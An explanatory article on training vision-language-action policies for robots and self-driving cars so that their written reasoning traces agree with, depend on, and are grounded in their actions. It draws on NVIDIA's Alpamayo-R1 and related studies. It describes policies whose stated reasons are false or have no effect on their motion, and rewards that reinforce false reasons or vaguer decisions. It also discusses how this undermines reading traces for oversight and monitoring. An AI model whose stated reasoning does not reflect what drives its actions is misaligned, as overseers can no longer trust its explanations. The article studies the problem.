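# Training vision-language-action policies so that their stated reasoning matches their actions

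## Robot policies that write before they act

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motion, such as gripper movements for a robot arm or a path for a car. Engineers start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people steering the arm or driving the car. In the simplest design, they sort every movement into numbered bins and add the bins to the model's vocabulary, so the model produces motion one token at a time, just as it produces text. Other designs use a separate decoder for the last step to output a smooth trajectory.

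A *reasoning VLA* is a policy that writes a short text before or while it moves, about what the cameras show and what the robot will do next. The text for one decision is called a *trace*. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2026) uses traces with four parts: a description of the scene, a plan for the whole task, a summary of what the robot has done so far, and the next step. A driving trace may be a single sentence that gives a manoeuvre and a reason for it.

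The text a policy writes often disagrees with the motion that follows. Since 2025, researchers have been training policies to make the two match, and several of their methods make mismatches rarer. But a match may not mean the text is trustworthy.

### Where the idea came from

Language models answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first, a practice known as chain of thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to robots in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, with little change to the model itself. Other AI models annotate existing demonstrations with text, such as a plan, the current subtask, the direction of the next movement, the position of the gripper and boxes around the relevant objects. The policy learns to predict this text followed by the action tokens. At run time, it writes the text first and then produces an action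 with the text in its context.

On tasks that tested generalisation, writing before acting raised success by 28 percentage points over OpenVLA, an open-source policy that writes nothing. It also makes policies slower. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) measured such a policy at just over one decision a second, compared with three or four for the same architecture without the text. To reduce the delay, Lin and colleagues designed a policy that writes only at key moments, such as when it has finished a subtask or failed to grasp something. At each step it first emits a marker for either writing or acting. While it acts, it uses current images and its most recent text, which may be out of date.

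Zawalski and colleagues already warned that their model could deviate from its own plan. The reason is visible in the mathematics. Write $o$ for the observation (images, instruction, the robot's own recent motion), $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the action. Then

$$p(z, a \mid o) = p(z \mid o)\; p(a \mid z, o).$$

The first factor is the probability of writing a given trace after seeing the scene, and the second is the probability of an action given both the trace and the scene. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy that outputs a trace and an action, even if the trace has no effect on the action. In that case, $p(a \mid z, o)$ is the same for every possible $z$.

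NVIDIA's driving policy in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes one sentence linking a cause to a decision, and a separate decoder then produces about six seconds of trajectory. The decoder receives the model's internal state for the camera images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. A car that has been slowing for the last two seconds will probably keep slowing, so the decoder can learn to predict this from the recent motion without using the sentence.

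### Agreement, dependence and grounding

A car that writes "stop for the pedestrian" may or may not then brake. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that such a sentence implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the car's slowing down. The discussion below separates three properties.

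*Agreement* means that the action does what the trace says it will do. The car writes "stop" and stops.

*Dependence* means that the action would change if the meaning of the trace changed and everything else stayed fixed. For example, a car whose decision to stop depends on its trace would no longer stop if the trace were changed to "the road is clear, keep going" and the images stayed the same.

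*Grounding* means that what the trace says about the scene is true of the scene. There is a pedestrian.

Agreement, grounding and dependence also require different checks. A log of traces and trajectories is enough to measure agreement, while checking grounding requires the camera footage as well. Testing dependence requires editing the trace and running the policy again, because a log of normal driving doesn't show whether the trace affected the action.

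A policy's stated reasoning can match its actions even when the actions don't depend on the reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in driving models, includes a test in which the researchers forced contradictory rationales onto the same scene, one calling for emergency braking, another for a turn, and another for hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had access to the images or the car's recent motion. So such a model may well write "stop for the pedestrian" and stop, but it would have stopped even with "accelerate" in its context. Manalu and colleagues found that rationales had similarly weak effects in four driving models.

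A policy's reasoning can be grounded in the scene even when its actions don't agree with that reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add a cyclist to the road ahead. Two policies produced text that reflected the hazard but did not act on it as written. One wrote that it should slow down, and then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's series, wrote that it would yield, and then steered without braking.

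A robot's actions can also match its text when the text is wrong. Zawalski and colleagues report a robot that labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and reached for it. In the driving case, the car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "stop for the pedestrian", and brakes hard.

The least intuitive combination is dependence without agreement, in which the stated reasoning changes the action but the action doesn't match the reasoning. Suppose a car stays at 50 km/h with "the road is clear" in its context, but with "stop for the pedestrian" it slows to 30 km/h and drives over the crossing without stopping.

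### Text that helps and text that reflects the decision

Foutter and colleagues distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects the process by which the policy chose its action. A trace can be functional without being faithful, so the fact that a policy drives better with reasoning than without does not show that it chose its actions the way the trace describes.

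Chen and colleagues supply the clearest evidence that a policy can benefit from training on reasoning text without writing any when it acts. To find out why reasoning text helps robots, they built a variant of the training recipe for each candidate explanation. In one variant, they randomly dropped the text from some training examples and had the trained policy write nothing at test time. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the policy that wrote out its full reasoning. Most of the benefit had come from *learning* to produce the text, which apparently led the model to represent the things the text mentions. Extra computation does not explain the benefit, since success fell by 3.8 points on average when the researchers gave a policy meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning.

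Chen and colleagues point out that this result has limits. LIBERO-90 is narrow, and its reasoning texts vary so little within a task that a model can learn them during training. On the more varied Bridge tasks, with a real robot arm, writing the text at test time helped. Without it, the same policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. So the text may matter at run time in some settings, but a gain in success rate from training on traces is not evidence that it does.

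Foutter and colleagues ran a small check on 200 driving scenes, in which an annotator compared reasoning traces from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's even where the trace had stayed the same or become worse. This is consistent with a policy that learns to drive better by some means other than its written reasoning. But one annotator's judgments of whether text fits a scene cannot establish what the text does inside the model, and the researchers call the coupling between the two inconclusive.

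In the strictest version of full faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues state, the scene influences the action only through the reasoning trace. If "lane keeping" is overwritten with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the policy cannot use the images to recover the old plan. Few practical policies could meet that standard, and it is doubtful that they should. "Stop for the pedestrian", for example, does not give the position of the crossing, so a car must also look at the road to stop in the right place. Dependence is a weaker requirement, met when the meaning of the text makes a difference to the action. Agreement between the trace and the action does not establish even this. Foutter and colleagues, who train policies with a learned consistency critic called Pinocchio, concede that a policy can write perfectly consistent traces while computing its actions by a path that bypasses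 them.

### Two ways of training

Nearly every method for producing agreement builds on one or both of two standard procedures.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate recorded examples, each containing a scene, a written trace and a demonstrated motion. It adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded trace and motion more probable. This training never compares the trace the model would write by itself with the motion it would then produce.

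Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. For one input the policy produces several *rollouts*, each consisting of a trace and an action. A reward function gives rollout $i$ a score $r_i$, and the rollout's *advantage* is that score minus the group's mean:

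$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative one less so. Suppose the car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and the reward measures only how well the car drives. With invented scores, a group of four might look like this:

| Rollout | Trace | Motion | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Stops smoothly before the crossing | 0.9 | +0.4 |
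| 2 | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Brakes late, stops on the crossing | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | "The road is clear, keep going" | Stops before the crossing, a little roughly | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Does not brake | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The mean is 0.5. The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.34 here, which puts easy and hard inputs on a common scale. *Alpamayo-R1* leaves that step out. Both methods penalize the policy for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the one that supervised fine-tuning produced.

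Rollout 3's trace is false and contradicts its motion, but the advantage applies to the whole rollout, so training reinforces the false sentence along with the good braking. Training also makes the true sentence in rollout 4 less likely, along with the failure to brake. Over the group, the advantages sum to −0.2 for "stop for the pedestrian" and +0.2 for "the road is clear". Such accidents may average out over thousands of groups, and they will if true sentences tend to come before better driving. If the motion doesn't depend on the text, there is no such tendency, and the reward doesn't consistently favor either true or false sentences. This is why researchers are interested in adding a second reward that depends on the trace.

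### Why anyone wants agreement

One motive for this training is better control. Policies often write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out, as *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found with a robot arm. If a policy is better at planning than at acting, following its written plan more closely would help it complete more tasks.

A written plan also lets a person correct the robot by editing the text. When Zawalski and colleagues had people give feedback on the robot's text and fed the revised version back to the policy, success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using DeepThinkVLA, a manipulation policy that writes before each short burst of movement. They gave it instructions naming the wrong object, then replaced its written reasoning with what it writes when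 the instruction is right. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, but the robot still ended 38 points below its normal performance.

That result directly measures how much the actions depend on the text, in a policy of the same general kind as the driving models that ignored their rationales. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks that share a single tabletop scene, so the robot can tell which one to do only from language. A road scene usually determines most of what a driver should do next, so the text adds less information. Rewriting a reasoning trace corrects a robot only where its motion depends on the text, no matter how well the two agree in normal operation.

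The third motive is oversight. *Alpamayo-R1* lists readable rationales, safety cross-checks and run-time monitoring among the advantages of text-based reasoning. An automatic monitor could compare the sentence with the planned path and raise an alarm when they conflict, which would have some use even if the two agreed only occasionally. But the planned path already shows whether the car is about to stop. The sentence could add the reason, which would give some indication of whether the car will also stop for the next pedestrian. It can do this only if it is true of the scene and the braking depends on it.

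## Teaching the plan and the motion from the same examples

Nearly every recipe for a reasoning VLA begins with *joint supervision*, which is supervised fine-tuning on both the reasoning trace and the motion. After this stage alone, NVIDIA's driving policy scored only 0.62 out of 1 for agreement between its text and its motion, even though the two match in every training example.

### The joint loss

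Training lowers a number called the loss. Write $z^*$ for the labelled trace and $a^*$ for the demonstrated action. The joint loss for one example is

$$L = -\log p(z^* \mid o) \;-\; \log p(a^* \mid z^*, o).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the trace, which is large when the model gives the labelled words a low probability. The second term is the cross-entropy on the action, computed with the labelled trace in the model's context.

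This form requires the motion to consist of tokens. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA describes about the next six seconds as 64 steps, each with an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends). Sorting these values into bins gives 128 action tokens per trajectory. NVIDIA's formula doesn't weight text and motion separately, so if every token counts once, a 40-token sentence supplies about a quarter of the terms.

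The car never executes those 128 tokens, because producing them one at a time would take too long. The real trajectory comes from the separate decoder, which NVIDIA trains by *flow matching*. Take the demonstrated action $a^*$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$a_t = t\,a^* + (1-t)\,\epsilon.$$

The decoder receives the mixture and predicts the direction from the noise to the action, which is $a^* - \epsilon$. Its loss is the size of the error:

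$$L_{\text{flow}} = \big\lVert v(a_t, o, z^*) - (a^* - \epsilon) \big\rVert.$$

At run time, the decoder starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. It can use the language model's internal state at every layer, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes.

NVIDIA also blocks the decoder's loss from changing the language model, so a bad trajectory from the decoder never affects how the language model writes. The decoder must relearn, from its own loss, any match the language model has learned between its sentence and its action tokens.

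Other designs let that signal through. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and other institutions, presents a robot-arm policy called ERVLA with the loss

$$L = \lambda_{\text{vlm}} L_{\text{vlm}} + \lambda_{\text{flow}} L_{\text{flow}} + \lambda_{\text{choice}} L_{\text{choice}} + \lambda_{\text{score}} L_{\text{score}}.$$

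The first two terms are the cross-entropy on the trace and the flow-matching loss. The other two train the language model to propose several candidate movements and estimate the error of each. Engineers can use the weights $\lambda$ to favour better text or better motion, but none of the four terms compares the text the policy writes with the motion it produces.

### How NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video segments

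Drivers don't write down their reasons, so someone has to add reasoning traces afterwards. NVIDIA did this in its Chain of Causation dataset, which has 700,000 labelled video segments. It designed the dataset to avoid three faults it had found in earlier driving datasets. Some explanations advised caution without naming a manoeuvre, some gave irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather, and some cited events that had not yet happened when the car acted.

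Each trace in the new dataset is built around a decision from a closed list, with seven options for speed and eight for steering. A labeller picks at most one of each type. The definitions separate manoeuvres that look alike, so slowing behind a car in the same stream of traffic counts as following, while slowing for a pedestrian counts as yielding.

Each sample has two seconds of past video and six seconds of future, divided at a *keyframe*. When the car reacts to something, the keyframe usually falls about half a second before the car's behaviour changes. For slower situations, such as waiting for a gap in the next lane, NVIDIA marks a window of time instead of a single point.

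Human labellers first watch only the two seconds of video before a keyframe and list whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian, a red light or a narrowing road. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the first decision the car takes after the keyframe, and write a sentence that cites only causes from their list. A second annotator checks each label, and auditors recheck 10 to 20 percent. One of their rules is to prefer the immediate cause, so if a car is third in the queue at a red light, the label should say it stopped for the car in front of it.

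People verify only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, NVIDIA uses AI models such as GPT-5, which receive the video, the car's trajectory and a list of *meta-actions*. These are named pieces of motion, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", that simple rules compute from the trajectory. NVIDIA instructs the models to find causes in the past video and to use the future to determine which decision the car made, because the same scene often permits more than one.

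To check the labels, NVIDIA used GPT-5 to answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered the decision, the presence of causes, and the link between the causes and the decision. GPT-5's grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones.

The 92% shows that the automatic grader is a fair substitute for a human one, but it doesn't measure how many labels are correct. The 132.8% is a relative gain over free-form text that did not have to name a decision or a cause. Both graders judge whether a reason is visible and plausible, but the driver may have had a different reason. If a driver slowed because a passenger asked to get out, and a pedestrian happened to be near the crossing, a label that gives the pedestrian as the reason could pass every check.

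### Labels written with the answer in view

The labelled trace agrees with the motion because the labeller inferred the decision from the motion. Labelling in hindsight is common in robotics. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also added its reasoning text to existing recordings. *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025) showed GPT-4o the agent's next action and asked for a reasonable rationale leading up to it.

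NVIDIA's timing rule stops a labeller from citing future events, but those events still influence which past facts the labeller cites. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb at the keyframe. The labeller will probably mention the pedestrian if the car then slows, but may write only that the lane is clear if the car drives on. The images up to the keyframe could be identical in both cases, and the policy has to write one of these explanations without seeing what comes next.

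Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied the same mismatch in language models. The writer of a hindsight trace $R$ sees both the question $Q$ and the answer $A$, and so samples from $P(R \mid Q, A)$. A model trained on the trace must later reason from $P(R \mid Q)$. They measure how strongly the answer guides the writing with a quantity they call trajectory anchoring:

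$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token. The score is high when giving the model the answer makes each token much easier to predict.

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer made trajectory anchoring slightly worse, raising it from 47.5 to 52.5 on a normalised scale, although fewer of the answer's own words appeared in the traces. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Anchoring fell to 33.3 when the writer first outlined abstract steps, such as "plan" or "evaluate", and then wrote the trace from the outline.

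NVIDIA's human labellers list possible causes before they see the future, so the outcome can influence only which listed cause they choose. NVIDIA instructs its AI labeller to look for causes in the past. If the future is already in the AI labeller's context, this instruction is similar to the kind that failed for Peng and colleagues.

Training on hindsight traces can lower a model's scores substantially. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, scored 70.0 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 33.3 after training on ordinary hindsight traces. Part of that drop probably came from the training questions, which were drawn from general chat and contained little comparable mathematics, because the model still fell to 44.2 when it trained on the best traces Peng and colleagues could produce. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended questions closer to the training data, training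 on ordinary forward reasoning gave a score of 45.2 and training on hindsight traces gave 44.0, so hindsight itself may do little harm on familiar questions. None of these experiments involved a robot, and a one-sentence driving trace has less room for bad reasoning habits than a long derivation, but in both cases the labeller can see information that the trained model can't.

### Why a low loss does not secure agreement

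The joint loss scores the action given the labelled trace, a practice known as *teacher forcing*. At run time, the policy chooses its action from $p(a \mid \hat z, o)$, where $\hat z$ is the trace it generated itself, so it can reach a low loss in training and still act in ways that contradict its trace.

One way is to ignore the text. Suppose the only question is whether to stop or go, and every labelled trace states correctly what the driver did. One policy always does what its text says. Another chooses its text and its action separately, each with the right frequency. With invented numbers for how often human drivers stop in a given scene, their losses are:

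| Drivers stop | Policy | Loss on trace | Loss on action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Follows its text | 0.61 | 0 | 100% |
| 70% of the time | Ignores its text | 0.61 | 0.61 | 58% |
| 99% of the time | Follows its text | 0.06 | 0 | 100% |
| 99% of the time | Ignores its text | 0.06 | 0.06 | 98% |

In the scene where drivers nearly always stop, ignoring the text adds only 0.06 to the loss, and the policy's actions still match its text 98% of the time. In the open scene, ignoring the text adds ten times as much. But if one scene in a hundred is that open, ignoring the text in those scenes raises the average loss by only 0.006. The policy's actions could contradict its text in 42% of them, and the training curve would barely change.

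In general, the lowest achievable cost of ignoring the trace is the conditional mutual information

$$I(a; z \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid z, o),$$

which is how much the trace reveals about the action beyond what the observation already reveals. If the images and recent motion settle the action, this is zero and the policy can ignore the text for free. NVIDIA's choice of data helps here. It keeps clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, and it places most keyframes before the car's own motion reveals that decision.

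Hindsight also raises this quantity, because a labelled trace contains information from the future. Training therefore rewards the decoder for using the text. But in training the word "yield" always comes before a car that yields, while at run time the policy predicts the word itself and may be wrong. A decoder that has learned to rely on labelled traces will carry the policy's mistakes into the motion.

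The loss also doesn't determine what the policy does when its text and images conflict, because they never conflict in a well-labelled dataset. Suppose the policy writes that it is slowing down for a cyclist when the road is empty. The decoder has no training example that pairs that sentence with an empty road, so it might slow down or drive on. Both behaviours are compatible with a perfect score on the training data.

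NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* says that supervised fine-tuning can produce reasoning that contradicts the trajectory, because joint optimisation does not explicitly require the two to match. It also warns that the model may cite causes absent from the scene. NVIDIA includes both problems among its reasons for adding reinforcement learning.

### When text and action come from separate observations

Some policies learn language and actions from different images. Engineers mix robot demonstrations with ordinary questions about internet pictures so that the model keeps its language skills while it learns to move. Dalal, Patel and colleagues tested three such policies, ChatVLA, MolmoAct and Magma, in *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. They asked each policy about its next step and compared the answer with the action it produced from the same robot image. A policy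 might answer "left" while moving the gripper up.

Answer and action agreed on the direction of movement between 15.5% and 20.9% of the time. Dalal and colleagues use six direction words elsewhere in the work, and uniform guessing among six would give about 17%. Agreement on whether the task was finished ranged from 24.6% to 48.1%.

Inaccuracy explains part of this. ChatVLA named the right direction 20.3% of the time and moved in it 20.4% of the time, so the two outputs had little competence to share. MolmoAct shows a clearer separation between answers and actions. Its actions were right 48.3% of the time and its answers 22.6%, but the two agreed only 15.5% of the time. These policies answered questions rather than writing a trace before acting, so the result shows what happens without joint supervision and does not measure how well joint supervision works.

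An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. When they trained a policy on reasoning text and on actions in separate halves of each batch, its success rate was only 1.9 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on actions alone. Training on the text first and on actions afterwards increased the gain to 5.4 points. They suspect that the model trained on mixed batches learned to reason and to act with largely separate parameters.

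The remedy that Dalal and colleagues propose takes the language labels from the demonstrations themselves. A program averages the arm's movement over a short stretch, discards stretches where it barely moves, finds the axis with the most movement, and picks one of six words, such as "up" or "left". The model must then predict that word from its internal state just before the first action token. The full loss is

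$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda_{\text{anchor}} L_{\text{anchor}} + \lambda_{\text{align}} L_{\text{align}},$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the cross-entropy on the direction word, and $L_{\text{anchor}}$ keeps the model's internal states close to those of a frozen copy from before robot training.

On LIBERO-Plus, which varies lighting, camera position and other conditions in simulated tasks, success rose from 85.1% to 90.3%. Anchoring alone reached 89.7%, so the direction words added little there. They helped more when the researchers swapped the positions of objects. Success was then about 6% with training on actions alone, 12.6% with anchoring, and 24.4% with anchoring and direction words. On a real robot arm, success rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only two successes in 20 trials.

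All of these measure task success. The main text gives no agreement score for the retrained policy, so the paper's claim to have removed the contradictions rests on indirect evidence. The model also predicts the word through a side branch and never passes it to the action decoder, so the word cannot affect the motion. If word and motion do agree more often after this training, it is because both come from the same internal state.

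### Which traces help control

The kinds of trace content that help a robot move aren't always those an overseer would want to read. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* tested these kinds of content one at a time on VLABench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A policy with no trace succeeded 19.0% of the time there.

| Content of the trace | Change in success (percentage points) |
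|---|---|
| Path of the gripper through the image | +4.8 |
| Direction of the next movement | +4.1 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 |
| Overall plan | −0.8 |
| Reasons | −1.0 |
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 |
| Direction of movement and reasons | +5.2 |
| All fields | +8.2 |

The small drops may be noise. Text that restates the coming motion in words or coordinates helps by itself, but reasons help only when combined with such text, and then by about one point. An engineer who chose trace contents by success rate alone would start with descriptions of the movement and might never add the reasons, which an overseer needs most.

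Reasons seem to matter more in driving. NVIDIA compared three versions of its three-billion-parameter model by the average distance, over six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of six predicted paths. The error was 0.976 metres for a model trained on trajectories alone, 0.927 with meta-actions (a bare list of manoeuvres) added, and 0.908 with Chain of Causation traces. On a set of difficult scenes, a smaller model's error fell from 0.994 to 0.928 and then 0.868. The full traces also name higher-level decisions that the meta-actions leave out, so their advantage cannot be credited to the reasons alone.

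Inaccurate traces can make a policy perform worse. When the Tsinghua and Xiaomi team pretrained a policy on real robot recordings with automatically generated boxes around objects, its success rate fell by 6.1 points. The boxes shifted between nearly identical frames, so the model had to learn different text for almost the same scene. Randomly omitting the trace from some training examples reduced the decline to 1.0 point.

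More data didn't help the design in which the policy writes its reasoning trace before producing action tokens. After pretraining on four collections of labelled recordings, its success rate on familiar tasks was 3.6 points lower than with no such pretraining. The team attributes this to errors in the trace, which carry over into the action tokens that follow. The recordings come from different robots, which could also have hurt. But ERVLA improved steadily as its labelled pretraining data grew, which makes the team's explanation more likely, even though ERVLA differs from the weaker design in several respects.

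ERVLA is trained on reasoning traces but acts without writing any, like the policy that did almost as well on LIBERO-90 without its text. It succeeded 86.9% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, against 70.8% for a version trained without traces. Chen and colleagues also tested putting traces in a policy's context during training without having the policy predict them. This gained 2.9 points, less than training the policy to write them. However, an overseer has no text to read when a policy acts without writing traces.

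## Rewarding a match between the stated manoeuvre and the trajectory

NVIDIA uses a rule-based reward to reduce the disagreement that remains after supervised training. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a reasoning trace and predicts a trajectory, and a program checks whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre stated in the trace. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Together with a reward for good reasoning, this raised agreement in a small version of the policy from 0.62 to 0.85.

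Unlike the joint loss, this reward applies to the trace the policy itself generated and the motion it then predicted. But it does not depend on whether the stated reason is true, so a policy that outputs "keep going" and drives through an occupied crossing gets the full reward.

### The matching rule

The program starts by converting the trajectory into meta-actions. *Alpamayo-R1* defines seven for speed (gentle acceleration, strong acceleration, gentle braking, strong braking, holding speed, stopping, reversing) and seven for steering (left, right, sharp left, sharp right, reversing left, reversing right, going straight). Each describes what the car is doing at one instant, so a manoeuvre is usually a sequence of several. A left lane change, for example, is "steer left", a brief "steer right" to straighten the car, and then "go straight".

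The program then parses the trace for the intended manoeuvre, using the same closed list of decisions as the training labels. Write $d_{\text{long}}(z)$ and $d_{\text{lat}}(z)$ for the intended behaviour along and across the lane, and $m_{\text{long}}(a)$ and $m_{\text{lat}}(a)$ for the meta-actions in the trajectory. The reward is

$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_{\text{long}}(z) \sim m_{\text{long}}(a) \text{ and } d_{\text{lat}}(z) \sim m_{\text{lat}}(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

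where $\sim$ means that the rules accept the pair. A trace that names no recognisable decision also earns 0.

A trajectory is rewarded only if it matches the stated manoeuvre both along and across the lane, so a car that brakes as stated but drifts out of its lane receives no reward. If mismatches in the two directions were independent and equally common, an overall score of 0.62 would mean that about 79% of trajectories matched in each direction.

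The October 2025 version of the paper doesn't list the matching rules, so it is hard to tell how strict they are. "Stop for the red light" matches only a trajectory that includes a stop. "Follow the car ahead" could match holding speed, gentle braking or gentle acceleration. If the rules accept all three, the reward favours vaguer decisions, since they are easier to match.

Meta-actions also don't record where the car is relative to its surroundings. A car that halts a metre before the crossing and one that halts on it both brake and then stop, so both match "stop for the pedestrian".

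### The reasoning grade and the trajectory reward

A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason, grades each trace from 0 to 5. Its inputs are the camera images from the moment of the decision, the labelled trace and the policy's trace. Under the rubric in *Alpamayo-R1*, the grade depends on how well the policy's trace matches the label in both behaviour and causes. A 5 means that both are fully consistent, a 3 means that the behaviour is roughly correct but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 1 means that the behaviour is wrong. NVIDIA argues that such models can judge driving explanations reliably even if they are poor at writing them.

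This grade is the only reward that covers the stated cause, and it compares that cause with a label written in hindsight. The policy can therefore lose points for stating a true cause that the label omits, or score well for stating a false one that the label includes.

The third reward concerns the motion alone:

$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_1 D + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 J.$$

$D$ is the squared distance from the human driver's path, $C$ is 1 if the predicted path hits anything and 0 otherwise, and $J$ measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Each grows as the trajectory gets worse, so the weights $\lambda$ must be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

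NVIDIA added the rewards together in its experiments, but the October 2025 paper doesn't give their relative weights. In its results, the paper also calls the last reward a "safety reward" without specifying which of the three trajectory terms this reward includes.

### Four rollouts scored by hand

Suppose the car approaches a crossing with no traffic light and a pedestrian on it. The human driver stopped, and the label is "yield to the pedestrian, keep lane". The scores below are invented. They divide the reasoning grade by 5 to give it the same range as the match score, subtract 1 for a collision, and leave out distance and jerk.

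| Trace | Motion | Grade ÷ 5 | Match | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yield to the pedestrian, keep lane" | Stops before the crossing | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "Stop for the red light, keep lane" | Stops before the crossing | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| "The road is clear, keep speed and lane" | Does not brake | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| "Yield to the pedestrian, keep lane" | Does not brake | 1.0 | 0 | −1 | 0.0 |

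The rule compares only the stated manoeuvre, "stop" or "keep lane", with the trajectory. A policy earns a reward of 1 for stopping after "yield" and for driving on after "the road is clear". It also earns 1 if it says it is stopping for a red light that doesn't exist and then stops. Changing or removing that reason would not change the reward.

Subtracting the group's mean gives the advantages under different combinations of rewards:

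| Rollout | Match only | Grade only | Grade and match | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yield", stops | +0.25 | +0.35 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| "Red light", stops | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| "Road is clear", drives on | +0.25 | −0.45 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| "Yield", drives on | −0.75 | +0.35 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Training on the match reward alone reinforces driving into the pedestrian as strongly as stopping, as long as the stated manoeuvre matches the trajectory. Training on the grade alone reinforces writing "yield" and driving on as strongly as writing "yield" and stopping, because the grade doesn't depend on the trajectory. Using all three rewards separates the safe trajectories from the unsafe ones, but the output with the false red light still gets a positive advantage because half the group scored lower.

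The weights affect which behaviour training reinforces. If the grade were added to the sum without being divided by 5, the rollout in which the car writes "yield" and hits the pedestrian would total 4, above the group mean of 3.5, so training would make it more likely. The rollout in which the car stops for the imaginary red light would total 3, so training would make it less likely.

NVIDIA's version of GRPO also turns the advantages into weights,

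$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta A_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta A_j)},$$

and raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its weight. Equal weights would leave the policy unchanged on average, so in a group of four, a weight above 0.25 makes a rollout more likely. With all three rewards and $\beta = 1$, the weights in the example are 0.54, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.07, and the false red light is just above the line. With $\beta = 5$, the correct rollout takes 0.95 of the weight and the false red light falls to 0.05. The setting of $\beta$ can thus determine whether training reinforces a false reason that accompanies good driving.

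Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so NVIDIA focuses it on selected scenes. It picks those where the policy's probabilities for its rollouts differ most from the distribution that the rewards imply, then adds a similar number of random scenes. In the example, the scene would be a good candidate if the policy strongly preferred to write "yield" and drive on.

### What each reward changed

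NVIDIA tested the rewards on a version of the policy with half a billion parameters. For each scene, the policy produced six rollouts, and NVIDIA scored the most likely one. ADE, or average displacement error, is the mean distance between the predicted path and the human driver's. *Alpamayo-R1* reports these results:

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters (%) |
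|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

The reasoning reward improved the text considerably but made agreement and driving accuracy slightly worse. NVIDIA concludes that optimising for reasoning quality alone can produce fluent explanations that have little to do with the action. The hand-scored example suggests this could happen because a rollout with the right sentence earns a high grade whatever the car does. Training then moves the text towards the labels without rewarding motion that matches it.

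The fall to 0.53 is also weak evidence about whether the motion depends on the text. If the motion had closely followed the text, better text should have brought the motion closer to the human driver's and lowered ADE.

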